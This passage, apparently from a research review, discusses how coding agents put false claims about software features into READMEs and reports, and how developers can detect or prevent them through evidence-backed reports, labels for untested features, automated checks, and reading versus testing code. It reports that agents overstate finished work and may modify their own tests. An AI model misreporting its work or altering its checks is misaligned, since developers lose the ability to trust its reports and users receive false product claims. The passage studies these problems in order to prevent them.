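Finally, the developer has to find other copies of the claim. The line "Compete with players worldwide in real time" could also appear on the game's shop page, in its help screen and in translations. Copies are often reworded, so a search should include terms such as "online", "multiplayer" and "live rankings". The developer should check the instructions that an agent reads before each task especially carefully. One interviewee called his project's file of such instructions "the most important asset". If the false claim remains in the instructions, the agent may well put it back into the README.

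### Practices that might prevent false claims

Instead of saying "Online scores are done", an agent could report what a check established: "In version 14, a score from a laptop appeared on a phone on another network. I tested two players once and did not test a lost connection." The agent then claims less, and the reader can see what to test next. Yang and colleagues cite a recommendation by Hasan and Biswas to tie such reports to the commands an agent ran, the lines it changed and checks of the resulting state. This is sensible advice, but Yang and colleagues cite no trial that measured whether it reduces errors.

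More studies have examined attaching evidence to each claim, with mixed results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention several tools that link claims to the records behind them. Xu and colleagues found that adding evidence to an agent's reports helped readers answer questions about its work. But in Grunde-McLaughlin's second study, one person accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of", so evidence can reassure a reader without proving the claim. In the Stack Overflow survey, 93% of respondents considered it at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources, which shows that they want evidence but doesn't show that it makes them more accurate.

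The evidence for labelling untested features is weaker. In the same second study, people recognized wrong answers as wrong 65% of the time with a display that listed requirements and assumptions, compared with 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. One participant liked that the list showed what the agent could not find. But people used each display on different tasks, and the displays differed in more than the labels. Wu and colleagues cite research finding that people pay less attention to repeated warnings, so labelling every untested detail could backfire. Labelling only the untested features that matter most to users would probably work better.

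Developers can also check a description before publishing it. This is the best supported of these practices because researchers have at least measured how many errors FaithDetector and some other checks find. It is still unknown how many fewer false descriptions would reach users if projects required such checks.

Other proposals would involve the developer earlier. In *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of the 21 experienced users surveyed preferred agents to check in at key milestones. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal before starting and preview the effects of an action before asking for approval. They present these as ideas to test, and ask whether previews would improve decisions or only raise confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin's results make the second possibility a serious concern.

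### Reading code or testing it

Some developers believe that good tests could make reading code unnecessary. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees said he would treat the source code as "a complete black box" if people took full responsibility for the tests and the specification captured exactly what the designers wanted. Another said, "I read every single line," and his colleagues rely on his knowledge of how the code works when they make decisions about connecting systems.

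Programmers rarely inspect the machine instructions that compilers produce from their programs, which is a precedent for not reading generated code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes how people came to rely on proofs and systematic tests of compilers instead. But it points out that coding agents have to infer what a vague request means and may modify their own tests. An agent may be given only a request like "make it multiplayer", while a compiler is given a program in a language with defined rules.

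The volume of code is a reason to favour testing over reading. The same work cites a developer who said that a week's code changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At a hypothetical 500 lines an hour, reading 20,000 lines would take 40 hours, a full working week. Tests can also expose faults that readers overlook, such as the one in the tie-breaking code.

Reading the code has advantages over testing for other claims. A competent reader who finds no code for communicating with other devices in a small game can be more certain that it has no online mode than a tester who fails to find one. A reader can also notice a missing permission check, as specialists did with Cloudflare's Matrix server. These advantages depend on the reader's knowledge, as the example of the developer who was new to Go shows.

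Reading the code may also help developers understand a program well enough to change it later. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people finish an initial task but reduced their understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when people later had to extend the program without the agent. The result suggests that understanding the code is useful, but it does not show that reading every line is the best way to understand it.

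An experiment comparing code reading with testing could settle much of this. Researchers could give developers some programs whose descriptions contain planted false claims about missing features, special cases and permissions, and others whose descriptions are accurate. They could randomly assign developers to read the code, test it or do both, give everyone the same amount of time, and count the errors found and the false alarms. Weeks later, each developer would modify a program they had checked, without using an agent.

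If testers found as many errors of every kind and did equally well at the later task, developers would have little reason to read every line. If testers missed mainly permission errors, developers could read just the code that controls access.
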